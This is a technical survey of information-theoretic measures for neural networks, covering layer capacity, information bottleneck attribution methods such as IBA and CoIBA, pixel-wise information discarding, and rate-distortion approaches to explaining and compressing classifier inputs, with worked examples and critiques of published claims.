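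Marshall and Kirchner measured redundancy in trained networks by fitting a power law to the spectrum, with the i-th eigenvalue proportional to i^α. A more negative α means a steeper fall and more redundancy. They estimate that redundancy reduces the capacity of a layer with m units by about |α| m log(m/e). With base-2 logarithms and an α of −1, a layer of 512 units at 8 bits each keeps only about 230 of its 4,096 bits. For an α of −2 the result is negative, so the formula can only be a rough guide. At high signal-to-noise ratios, the Gaussian formula would give half the reduction, because eigenvalues are variances, not amplitudes.

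The main network was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images, rather than a classifier. Its exponent was slightly below −1 in the early layers, above −1 in the middle layers and at or below −1 in the final layers, so the middle layers were the least redundant. More dropout in training generally made the exponent more negative. In GPT-2 XL, a language model, the exponent stayed above −1 in every layer. The exponents are approximate because the fits used only the 10th to 50th components and the autoencoder's later layers deviated from a power law.

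### The inputs that reach capacity

A layer's capacity can be many times larger than the information it carries in normal use. For example, if only one image in 100 shown to the cat and dog classifier is a dog, the mutual information is 0.035 bits, about a ninth of the capacity, even though accuracy rises to 99.5%.

The gap can be very large for a wide layer. A layer of 512 on-off units has up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, activation patterns. If the inputs can produce all of them, the capacity is 512 bits. A trillion different photographs, shown equally often, could use at most log₂ 10¹², or 39.9 bits, of that capacity.

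The channel reaches its capacity only if every pattern is equally common. The trillion photographs account for at most a trillion patterns, so the chance that a randomly drawn input would share a pattern with any of them is less than one in 10¹⁴¹. Almost all the inputs would have to be something other than these photographs, and many would probably look like noise to a person. The maximisation does not depend on what the inputs look like, because any input that produces a new pattern is as good as any other. The same is true of the channel from input to the 1,000 labels, where a photograph and a meaningless image that gets the same label are interchangeable.

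The capacity of a layer with continuous activations, calculated in isolation, may depend on signals that the rest of the network cannot produce. For example, the Gaussian channel reaches its capacity only with a Gaussian signal, which is negative half the time if it is centred on zero, but a layer that receives its input from ReLU units never gets a negative number.

Brains may have a similar surplus. McDonnell and colleagues cite Landauer's estimate that a person accumulates about two billion bits in a lifetime, far fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Landauer suggested that researchers look for models that make "profligate use of capacity" instead of economising on storage.

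The definition of capacity allows inputs to be restricted to natural images, but nobody has a complete list of natural images or a precise rule for what counts as one. Using the test set as the list doesn't help, because a deterministic layer that gives each image its own activations would again have the maximum capacity possible for that number of images.

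## Measuring which parts of one input a prediction needs

Mutual information and capacity describe how a classifier behaves over a whole distribution of inputs. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled a particular photograph "school bus" needs a score for each part of that photograph. Attribution methods provide such scores, usually as a heatmap laid over the image. Many rely on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a pixel changes, and their scores have no natural unit. A smaller group adds noise to measure how much of the image the network can do without, and some of these methods give scores in bits.

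### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), which applies the information bottleneck to a finished network and a single image. The network's weights stay fixed. The method works on the activations T of one hidden layer:

1. Run many images through the network and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation.
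2. Give each activation a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and replace the activation with Z = λT + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged. If λ is 0, the next layer receives only noise.
3. Start with every λ at about 0.993, so that almost everything passes. Then adjust the mask to minimise the classification error plus β times an estimate of the information that gets through.
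4. For each activation, compute the divergence, in bits, of Z's distribution for this image from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Add up the divergences at each location of the layer and stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

The noise has the same mean and spread as the activation so that later layers still receive values in their usual range. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask slightly, because some layers skip parts of their input, which gives an unblurred mask a grid pattern.

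The optimisation takes ten steps, with ten noisy copies of the image at each step, so one heatmap requires 100 runs of the network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists the need to optimise separately for every map as the method's drawback. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask directly, but its maps did worse in nearly all their tests.

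### Why the score is an upper bound

The information that gets past the mask is

I(T;Z) = average over T of D[p(z|t) ‖ p(z)],

where D is the divergence. The distribution p(z) is unknown, because computing it would require averaging over every activation the layer can produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with the Gaussian from step 4, called q(z), which treats all activations as independent. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) inside the logarithm gives

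average of D[p(z|t) ‖ q(z)] = I(T;Z) + D[p(z) ‖ q(z)].

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information.

Take a single Gaussian unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let λ be 0.5, so that Z is half signal and half noise. When the activation is t, Z has mean 0.5t and variance 0.25, while q has mean 0 and variance 1. The divergence between these two Gaussians is

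½ [0.25 + 0.25t² − 1 − ln 0.25] nats = 0.459 + 0.180t² bits.

Since t² averages 1, the bound averages 0.64 bits. Signal and noise each contribute a variance of 0.25 to Z, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and the true mutual information is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.50 bits. The bound exceeds this by 0.14 bits, which is D[p(z) ‖ q(z)]. This divergence is positive because the mixture has a variance of only 0.5.

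The bound applies to the average over inputs, but a heatmap shows the divergence for one image. With the same mask, an activation at its mean scores 0.46 bits, below the true average of 0.50, and an activation three standard deviations away scores 2.08 bits. A single score is therefore not an upper bound by itself, and unusually strong activations score higher than ordinary ones even under the same mask.

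The totals are also far larger than the information in a label. In one example from Schulz and colleagues, the heatmap reaches 3 bits per pixel on the faces of some monkeys. Even at one bit per pixel, a region of 10,000 pixels, about a fifth of a 224 by 224 image, would total 10,000 bits, while a label out of 1,000 carries at most 9.97. The totals are this large because the mask can only let activations through or obscure them with noise. It can't compute the label and transmit only that. Similarly, a sender who can only pass on individual coins has to send all eight to convey their parity, which is one bit.

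### What a score of zero guarantees

Schulz and colleagues guarantee that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction. The divergence is zero only if λ is zero, so the later layers received only noise from that region and the network still gave the label. They add that the network may still use the region without added noise.

In the hidden layer with two copies of the same coin flip, for example, either copy can score zero, although the unmodified network may use both. Similarly, if a photograph contains two dogs, the mask may discard one, and because the optimisation is random, another run might discard the other. Regions that score zero in the same run are jointly unnecessary, but the prediction may still need one of two regions that score zero in different runs.

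The guarantee also requires the classifier to still make the same prediction. With a very large β, every score falls to zero, but so does the probability of the correct class, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any region of that map. In practice, scores are close to zero rather than exactly zero, and small scores can add up. If 100,000 standardised Gaussian units each have a λ of 0.1, they score an average of 0.022 bits each, for a total of about 2,200 bits.

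The guarantee covers locations in the hidden layer, not pixels. In a convolutional network each activation depends on a patch of pixels, and neighbouring patches overlap. Blocking the activations at one location therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of the pixels beneath it, because they also feed activations at neighbouring locations.

"The prediction" here means the label the experimenter chose as the target. The ResNet-50 that Schulz and colleagues studied classified 76% of images correctly without a mask and 98% with masks fitted to the true labels. Accuracy rose because the mask can remove evidence against the target. For an image the network gets wrong, the map from such a mask shows what would have been enough for the right answer, not what led to the wrong one.

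### How the penalty and the layer change the map

The penalty weight β controls how much information gets through. Schulz and colleagues express it relative to k, the number of activations in the layer. Their ResNet-50 results follow, with information given as a share of the amount at the lowest of the four β settings.

| β | Information passed | Accuracy with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 100% | 96% |
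| 1/k | 47% | 100% |
| 10/k | 19% | 98% |
| 100/k | 4% | 43% |

Between the first and third rows, the information falls by a factor of more than five while accuracy hardly changes, so accuracy cannot be used to determine how many bits a region "really" provides. The heatmaps for 0.1/k and 1/k look much the same apart from their scale. Schulz and colleagues hope that a score in bits will allow comparisons between models, but these comparisons depend on β and the choice of layer.

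A late layer has a coarse grid, so its map is blurry when stretched over the image. An early layer has a finer grid, but the bound there is much too high. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a photograph of a broom and the image classifier VGG-16. With the noise in the fourth block of layers, the map highlighted the broom. As the noise moved towards the first layer, the information spread evenly over the image, including a trash can, and the broom faded from the map.

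The bound overestimates the information partly because q(z) treats the activations as independent, so it counts information more than once when several activations share it. An estimate that is too high makes the penalty too high, and the optimisation then removes activations that the prediction needs.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real network, so researchers use indirect tests. Schulz and colleagues tested heatmaps on 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a hand-drawn box around the object covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains n pixels, the heatmap's score is the share of its n highest-valued pixels that fall inside the box. Random pixel values give a score of 0.167.

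In a second test, they replaced square tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important. With a good map, the class probability falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. The table compares IBA, with β at 10/k, with the best of the other methods in each test.

| Test | IBA | Best other method |
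|---|---|---|
| Boxes, VGG-16 | 0.593 | 0.441 (layer-wise relevance propagation) |
| Boxes, ResNet-50 | 0.620 | 0.468 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, VGG-16 | 0.582 | 0.555 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, VGG-16 | 0.585 | 0.576 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, ResNet-50 | 0.572 | 0.565 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Tiles of 14 × 14 pixels, ResNet-50 | 0.571 | 0.577 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |

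IBA's small lead in the tile test is not strong evidence, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that test and used the recommended settings for the other methods. Its lead in the box test is much larger, but that test measures how well a method finds the object, and a network may rely on something else. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a locomotive that a network might recognise by its tracks.

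They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This should change any heatmap that explains the network. IBA's maps changed substantially as soon as the last layer was random. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a gradient method, stayed similar even when much of the network was random.

None of these tests checks the number of bits. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the results, because the order of the pixels and tiles would stay the same. The tests support IBA as a way of finding important regions, but only the derivation of the bound supports reading its scores as bits.

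### How much noise each pixel tolerates

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University adds noise to the pixels instead and observes a hidden layer, without involving the label. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, give each pixel i its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ and search for the largest noise that leaves the layer's activations nearly unchanged. The pixel's score is the differential entropy of its noise:

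Hᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe).

A high score means the pixel can vary a lot without affecting the layer, so the layer has discarded most of the pixel's information. The search maximises the sum of the scores while holding the average squared change in the activations at a fixed level. That level is a multiple of the change caused by adding the same small amount of noise to every pixel.

A second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, uses a decoder network trained to rebuild the image from the layer, and records how uncertain each rebuilt pixel is under the same kind of noise. The two measures can differ because the decoder may be able to infer a pixel from its neighbours even if that pixel doesn't affect the layer. If a layer outputs only the sum of all pixels, every pixel affects it but the decoder can't recover any of them.

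The group's 2022 revision, *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, argues that the measures allow fair comparisons between layers, and between networks with the same input size, because they are entropies. Ma and colleagues had tested this in 2019 by dividing one layer's weights by four and multiplying the next layer's by four, which leaves the network's output the same. This rescaling changed the gradient-based scores but not their own measures.

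That test is easy to pass, because the permitted change in the activations scales with the activations themselves. A harder test is possible for a linear layer, where one can solve the search exactly. Let aᵢ be the sum of the squared weights leading out of pixel i, and let ā be the average of these sums over all pixels. Noise on the pixels then changes the activations by Σ aᵢσᵢ² on average, and the best choice is

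σᵢ² = c ā/aᵢ,

where c is the same constant for every layer. The score therefore depends only on how sensitive the layer is to one pixel compared with the others.

A layer that copies all its pixels and a layer that outputs only their sum get identical scores, because every aᵢ is 1 in both. Yet the first layer discards nothing, while the second reduces the whole image to one number. The scores are the same because the measure adds independent noise to each pixel. It does not test the effect of raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount, which would leave the sum unchanged. Reconstruction uncertainty can distinguish the two layers, but its value also depends on how good the decoder is.

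Rescaling a single unit can also change the score without changing the function the network computes. If a layer copies two pixels, multiplying its first activation by ten and dividing the next layer's matching weights by ten leaves the function the same. But a₁ is now 100 and a₂ is still 1, so the noise variances go from c and c to 0.505c and 50.5c. The total score rises by 2.34 bits, as if the layer had started to discard information. The claim of fair comparison therefore fails for linear layers without an extra rule for scaling the units.

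The measures can still detect some real losses. When Ma and colleagues inserted a block into several ResNets that squeezed the features through eight channels, with no skip connection around it, the measured discarding rose clearly. They also compared the average scores of background and object pixels. In the 2022 version, more accurate networks usually had a larger gap between the two. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) used the same pixel scores to study how a small network learns from a larger one.

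### Counting pixels instead of bits

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for the smallest set of pixels that fixes the classifier's score. They keep the pixels in a set S, replace the others with random values, and define the distortion as half the average squared change in the score. Their "rate-distortion function" is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is within a chosen tolerance.

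For any tolerance below ¼, this quantity is the number of coins each coin-flip classifier reads, which is 1 for classifier A and 8 for classifier B. It is not a rate in Shannon's sense, since the Shannon rate is 1 bit for both classifiers.

Trying all possible sets is impractical, so Macdonald and colleagues mix each pixel with noise according to a mask value between 0 and 1, using the same formula as IBA. They then minimise the distortion plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. The table shows how this penalty differs from the information for one standardised Gaussian unit.

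| Mask value | Contribution to mask size | True information | Average IBA bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 bits | 0.64 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.18 bits | 3.19 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.63 bits | 6.63 bits |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

Raising a mask value from 0.9 to 0.99 hardly changes the size of the mask but more than doubles the information that passes through. A penalty on size is therefore small when a few pixels are kept perfectly intact, while a penalty on information favours passing many values with a little noise.

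Macdonald and colleagues report that, even with yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest set is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Approximating the smallest set is hard too. Keeping all d pixels gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest, and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α between 0 and 1. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out good answers for particular networks, but they do mean that a small set found in practice may not be the smallest.

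Their method approximates the distortion by passing Gaussian distributions through the network layer by layer. They tested it on 50 images of handwritten digits and 50 small colour photographs. They started from random images and restored the original pixels, most relevant first. On the digits, the distortion fell faster with their method than with any other they compared. For a digit 6, the map highlighted an area at the top that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8. On the photographs, their method beat the others when few pixels had been restored, but not at every stage.

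*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (2021) proposes fixing the mask size and then minimising the distortion, which avoids choosing a penalty weight. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, extended the approach to audio and to physical simulations of cities.

### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

Choosing a layer for IBA involves a trade-off, because late layers give blurry maps and the bound is poor at early ones. IBA also assumes that each location in the hidden layer corresponds to a location in the input. This is roughly true of convolutional networks but not of the recurrent networks once common for text. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a recurrent network, IBA gave high scores to every word of a film review. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) reports better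 results for transformers, the networks behind current language models, where IBA beat two standard attribution methods on four data sets.

InputIBA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a late layer to guide a mask on the pixels. It first runs IBA on the late layer. It then trains a small generator to find a pixel mask, λ_G, that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer as the IBA mask did. Finally, it optimises a second pixel mask, Λ, with λ_G built into the reference distribution.

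This last step changes what the bits mean. For a pixel one standard deviation above its mean and a Λ of 0.5, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 bits if λ_G is 0, 0.26 bits if λ_G is 0.5 and exactly zero if λ_G is 1. A pixel that the first mask lets through completely therefore adds no bits in the second. This helps direct the mask towards the right pixels, but the score is no longer an upper bound on the mutual information. The proof of the bound needs one reference distribution for all inputs, and here the reference depends on the image itself. If the reference followed each image perfectly, the average divergence would be zero however much information got through. IBA's guarantee about regions with zero bits no longer holds either, because a pixel can now pass through the mask and still score zero bits.

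Zhang and colleagues compared the maps using a box test that also takes into account how much of the map lies outside the box. On 1,000 images, InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA 0.356. Guided backpropagation also beat IBA, scoring 0.421, even though its maps barely change when the network is randomised. A method can therefore do well on such a test by drawing sharp outlines of objects, without explaining the classifier.

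InputIBA also did best on ImageNet in a test that deletes or inserts pixels in order of importance. In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed the most important pixels from a set of small photographs and retrained the network each time. Two methods with smoother maps did slightly better than InputIBA on this test until Zhang and colleagues smoothed its maps too. Computing one map for VGG-16 took 24 seconds on a single graphics card.

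### One mask for several layers

Another problem is that the map depends on the layer where IBA is applied. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied IBA to different layers of image classifiers built on transformers, which divide an image into patches. For one photograph, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while later layers highlighted the top and then the bottom of some wheels. No layer gave the best map for most images. Combining the maps helped only with images that the network classified confidently.

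CoIBA gives each patch a single mask value and adds noise according to that value in every layer from the 4th to the 12th. A mask value of zero therefore replaces the patch with noise in all these layers at once. If the prediction stays the same, the patch was unnecessary in all of them.

Hong and colleagues penalise only the information that passes the first mask, so that they don't have to set a separate penalty for each layer. They argue that this information is at least as large as the average information between consecutive masked layers, because information can only fall from layer to layer. The data processing inequality guarantees this for information about the original activations, but not for information between one noisy layer and the next. Suppose the first layer has one standardised Gaussian unit, the next layer copies it to ten units, and every λ is 0.5. The first mask passes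 0.50 bits. The ten noisy copies then carry ½ log₂ 6 = 1.29 bits about the noisy unit before them, and part of that is about the noise the first mask added. The average is 0.90 bits, which exceeds the proposed upper bound of 0.50 bits.

Neither the guarantee about patches with a mask value of zero nor the tests depend on this inequality. The deletion test removes important pixels first and the insertion test adds them first, so the average class probability should be low for deletion and high for insertion. For a medium-sized transformer, CoIBA scored 13.0 on deletion, compared with 17.2 for IBA, and 62.6 on insertion, compared with 59.1. CoIBA had the best scores on all ten transformers in the main comparison.

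Hong and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial bird images for which the important parts are known. CoIBA scored 89.8 overall and IBA 80.8. Almost all of the gain came from how properly the maps changed with the class being explained, on which CoIBA scored 98.2 and IBA 71.7. IBA was slightly better at finding all the important parts.

### Explaining matches between images and captions

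CLIP and similar models score how well an image matches a caption, so there is no class label to preserve. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) introduced M2IB, which uses the caption as the target when masking the image and the image as the target when masking the caption. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) proposed a different bottleneck for the same task.

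Both methods treat the caption as correct. If it doesn't match the image, the optimisation still looks for pixels that support it and produces a map. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call these maps forced explanations. Mismatches are common in internet data, and *TIB* cites a study of videos in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions.

TIB adds a small network that predicts how unreliable each pair is. When the predicted unreliability is high, the optimisation puts less weight on matching the caption and mixes in more noise. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on photographs with a marked object, measuring the overlap between the map and the object as a percentage of the total area they cover.

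| Caption | M2IB | Narrowing bottleneck | TIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.3 |
| Altered | 8.7 | 7.1 | 11.8 |

The narrowing bottleneck did worse than M2IB here. On another collection of images and captions, it was slightly better than M2IB at choosing parts of the image that preserve the match, but the results for words were mixed. TIB's maps overlapped most with the objects for both kinds of caption, though the overlap was modest even with correct captions.

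The predicted unreliability seems to matter. The maps got worse when Huang and colleagues replaced it with random or fixed values, and reversing it did the most damage on mismatched pairs. The predicted unreliability can also be high for a correct but vaguely worded caption. Longer optimisation lowered it for such captions, but it stayed high for altered ones. When a caption was unrelated to the image, TIB left the map largely blank.

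## Finding the fewest bits that preserve a classifier's predictions

Compression gives a more direct measurement for a whole collection of images than IBA and related methods, which describe one image at a time. An encoder turns each image into a short message, and a decoder turns the message back into an image for the classifier. The distortion is the share of images that the classifier labels differently after decoding. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the fewest bits per image that keep this share at or below D.

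The goal is to preserve the classifier's predictions, whether or not they match the true labels. If the classifier labels a photograph of a wolf as a dog, it should also label the decoded photograph as a dog.

### The cost of sending the label

If the classifier gives k labels equally often, the minimum is

R(D) = log₂ k − D log₂(k − 1) − h(D)

for D up to 1 − 1/k, and zero beyond that. This is the formula for capacity with evenly spread errors, with the disagreement rate in place of the error rate. For two labels it reduces to 1 − h(D), which is 1 bit per image if no predictions may change and 0.714 bits if 5% may. For 1,000 labels, the figures are 9.97 and 9.18 bits.

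A simple scheme lowers the rate from 1 bit per image to 0.9. The encoder sends nothing for every tenth image, and the decoder guesses the prediction. Half the guesses are wrong, so 5% of the predictions change. Getting close to 0.714 bits per image requires encoding many images together.

These figures are the same for every balanced two-class classifier, whatever parts of the input it uses, because the encoder can run the classifier and send its answer. Harell, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Applications*, describe such a scheme as a thought experiment. The encoder identifies a dog in a photograph and sends the label "dog", and the decoder returns a stock photograph of another dog. This preserves every prediction, although the decoder receives only the label.

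Harell and colleagues also proved that, for classification, the minimum is the same whether the encoder starts from the image or from any hidden layer, so it doesn't measure anything about individual layers either. It depends only on how often the classifier outputs each label. If a classifier labels 99% of its images "cat" and the rest "dog", 0.08 bits per image are enough. If 1% of predictions may change, the minimum is zero, because the decoder can always output "cat".

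Bajić (2025), in *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines*, used the same shortcut to compress MNIST digits. An older classifier that gets 99.44% of the digits right names each digit, and the encoder sends the name in 4 bits. Sending three digits at a time takes 10 bits, or 3.33 per image, just above the limit of log₂ 10 = 3.32. (Bajić also gives a variable-length code that averages 3.6 bits and presents it as a Huffman code, which would be the shortest possible. A code with six 3-bit words and four 4-bit words averages 3.4.)

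Learning how a classifier uses its input requires restricting the encoder. One can deny the encoder access to the classifier, require it to serve many tasks with one message, or make it compress each feature of the input separately.

### Withholding the classifier from the encoder

An encoder designed without information about the classifier needs some other goal, such as keeping the squared difference between the original and decoded inputs small. Harell and colleagues show how this can reduce accuracy, using an example with two classes of points, circles and squares. Each point has two coordinates, u and v. In both classes, u is spread evenly from 0 to 10, while v lies within 0.2 of 3 for circles and within 0.2 of 1 for squares. One bit is enough to identify the class. But the single bit that most reduces the squared error records whether u is above or below 5, which leaves the classifier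 wrong half the time.

With enough bits, the encoder separates the classes. Suppose it divides the plane into a grid of equal cells. With 2 bits, splitting u into four gives a smaller squared error than splitting both coordinates in two. With 3 bits, the grid with the smallest error separates the classes. If u ran from 0 to 20 instead, separating them would take 4 bits, even though the classifier ignores u. The number of bits therefore depends on how much irrelevant variation the inputs contain, which is a property of the data rather than the classifier.

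As a compromise, the encoder can aim for a small error in one of the classifier's hidden layers. In the example, Harell and colleagues add a layer that moves the two classes onto small, widely separated circles, and the best 1-bit code for that layer makes no classification errors. They argue that deeper layers of real networks are better targets because the classes are further apart relative to their spread. Their measure of this separation rises from 0.04 at the input to 1.0 in a late layer of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-50 it first falls to 0.02, so the rise is not as steady as they claim.

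Engineers may restrict the encoder because a camera or phone often lacks the computing power to run a large network. The device instead compresses the image and sends it to a server that can run the network. Research on this kind of compression is called coding for machines. When Harell and colleagues compressed images for an object detector, matching a deep layer instead of a shallow one saved 77% of the bits on average at the same detection accuracy. Changing which layer the decoder rebuilt made little difference when the encoder was still trained to match the same deeper layer.

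They also trained a compressor directly on the detection task for a newer model. It reached an average precision of 45% with 0.053 bits per pixel, while VVC, a standard video format, needed about 0.4 for the same precision. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, that is about 16,000 bits instead of 123,000.

Even these rates are far above the theoretical limits. Bajić estimates that about 150 bits could describe all the objects in such an image, assuming at most 15 objects in 98 possible positions. For ImageNet labels, the best compressor Bajić found uses at least 100 times the minimum at high accuracy. Some of this excess comes from deliberately simple encoders, such as the single lightweight layer that Harell and colleagues used in one experiment to suit small devices. The bit count of a restricted encoder therefore depends on the encoder as well as the classifier.

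### Requiring one message to serve many tasks

An encoder cannot just send the label if it has to serve many tasks, including some that nobody has thought of yet. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, calculated how many bits such an encoder needs. They define the set of tasks by changes to the input that should not matter, such as shifting or brightening an image. Two inputs are equivalent, written x ~ x⁺, if they differ only by such changes. A task Y belongs to the set if

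p(Y|x) = p(Y|x⁺) whenever x ~ x⁺.

The hardest task in the set is to identify which group of equivalent inputs x belongs to. A function M that does this is a maximal invariant, meaning M(x) = M(x⁺) exactly when x ~ x⁺. For every task in the set, M(X) predicts Y as well as the whole input does, because the probabilities of Y are the same for all inputs in a group.

The theorem measures errors by log loss, the average number of bits of surprise at the correct answer. If the loss on each task may rise by at most δ bits, the minimum rate is

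Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ = H(X) − H(X|M(X)) − δ,

or zero if δ is larger than H(M(X)). The groups must be countable and have finite entropy.

To prove this, let Z be the message. The extra loss on any task in the set is at most H(M(X)|Z), the remaining uncertainty about the group, and the task of naming the group reaches this limit. H(M(X)|Z) can therefore be at most δ, so the message must carry at least H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|Z) ≥ H(M(X)) − δ bits. An encoder can reach this rate by naming the group for some inputs and sending nothing for the rest.

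For eight fair coin flips whose order doesn't matter, M is the number of 1s, which has an entropy of 2.54 bits. A message of that average length is enough for every classifier that ignores the order, including classifier B, which computes the parity. Classifier A is not in this set because it depends on which coin comes first. If all sequences with the same parity count as equivalent, M is the parity and the minimum drops to 1 bit. If no two sequences are equivalent, the minimum is 8 bits. The minimum depends only on the set of tasks, so it is the same for every classifier in the set.

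Nobody can list the groups for real images, so Dubois and colleagues trained networks on randomly altered copies. Their variational invariant compressor (VIC) learns to rebuild the original image from an altered copy. Their other method, BINCE, learns to pick out two altered copies of the same image among copies of other images. Both penalise long messages, and a learned probability model converts the messages into actual bits.

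In the first MNIST experiment, all images of the same digit counted as equivalent, which makes the minimum 3.32 bits. VIC used 5.7 bits and BINCE 5.9. With two milder sets of alterations, which leave more of the image to preserve, VIC used 79.0 and 185.3 bits. On STL10, a collection of small photographs, the lossless PNG format took 14,200 bits per image, and a classifier got 80.8% of the images right. BINCE reached the same accuracy with about 117 bits per image, 121 times fewer.

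For larger images, they started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained a small compressor on a separate collection of photographs to compress CLIP's output. They then trained a classifier on the compressed output for each of eight data sets. The table compares the results with JPEG files and with a network that classifies the original images.

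| Data set | JPEG, bits per image | Compressed CLIP, bits per image | Accuracy from compressed CLIP | Accuracy from original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| STL10 | 47,100 | 1,340 | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| PCam (tissue samples) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 80.9% | 82.6% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 79.6% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Food | 154,000 | 1,270 | 88.3% | 81.8% |
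| Pets | 181,000 | 1,210 | 89.5% | 90.4% |
| Caltech | 169,000 | 1,340 | 93.4% | 94.5% |

The saving over JPEG ranges from 7 times on CIFAR-10 to 1,104 times on ImageNet, mainly because the JPEG files differ in size while the compressed output stays at 1,200 to 1,500 bits. JPEG is also easy to beat here because its designers wanted pictures to look right to people.

Classifiers with similar accuracy can make different predictions. The two ImageNet accuracies in the table belong to different classifiers, which could disagree on up to 47.6% of the images. The experiment therefore shows that 1,350 bits are enough for a good ImageNet classifier, but not that they preserve a particular classifier's predictions.

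Dubois and colleagues also conclude that the compressed output keeps everything needed for perfect classification, because they found no images that shared a message but had different labels. This check is too easy to pass, because 1,350 bits are enough to give almost every image its own message. Even a random code of that length would almost certainly pass.

### Preserving the image as well as the label

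Some messages have to serve a viewer and a classifier together. Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose (2025), in *A Theory of Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, study the minimum rate under two limits,

R(D,C) = min I(X;X̂), with average distortion at most D and H(Y|X̂) at most C.

The second limit caps the uncertainty about the label once the decoded input X̂ is known. If the input and the label are both single Gaussian numbers, R(D,C) is the larger of the rates that the two limits would require separately, because the same bits help satisfy both limits. A single encoder can also meet every combination of limits achievable at its rate, with a different decoder for each combination.

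The same rule applies to a fair coin whose label matches it nine times out of ten. Even a perfect copy of the coin leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label. If 0.722 bits of uncertainty are acceptable, the message may be wrong about the coin 12.5% of the time, by a formula in *Rate-Distortion-Classification Representation Theory for Bernoulli Sources* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Bose, 2026). Such a message takes 0.456 bits. A viewer who accepts errors about the coin 20% of the time needs only 0.278 bits, so 0.456 bits meet both requirements.

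These inputs consist of a single number, so every bit about the input also helps predict the label. In the circles and squares example, though, bits describing u don't help predict the class. The example is also a counterexample to another theorem in the 2025 paper, which states that requiring the best possible classification at a given rate at most doubles the squared error. One bit describing u leaves an average squared error of 3.10, while one bit describing the class leaves 8.35, or 2.7 times as much.

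Nguyen and colleagues saw the same competition on MNIST with 4.75-bit messages, each made of three numbers with three possible values. As they gave classification more weight in training, the decoded digits became blurrier. New decoders trained for a classification encoder still produced fairly good images, but no new decoder could recover class information that an encoder had not kept.

### A separate budget for each feature

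Murphy and Bassett restrict the encoder in a way that does reveal which parts of the input a model uses. In *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems* (2022), they point out that an ordinary bottleneck comes after the network has processed the whole input. The compressed version can therefore hold any function of the input, including the answer. The distributed information bottleneck instead compresses each feature Xᵢ on its own into a noisy version Uᵢ, before the network can combine them. Training minimises

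β Σ I(Uᵢ;Xᵢ) − I(U;Y),

where U stands for all the compressed features together. The penalty weight β rises during a single training run, which produces a series of models that use less and less information. To study an existing classifier, one could put its predictions Ŷ in place of Y.

Classifier A needs 1 bit and classifier B needs 8, so this approach distinguishes them, as does counting the coins each one reads. A partial budget is nearly useless for B. When noise turns over a tenth of the coins, the budget is still 4.25 bits, but as found earlier, those bits carry only 0.02 bits of information about the parity.

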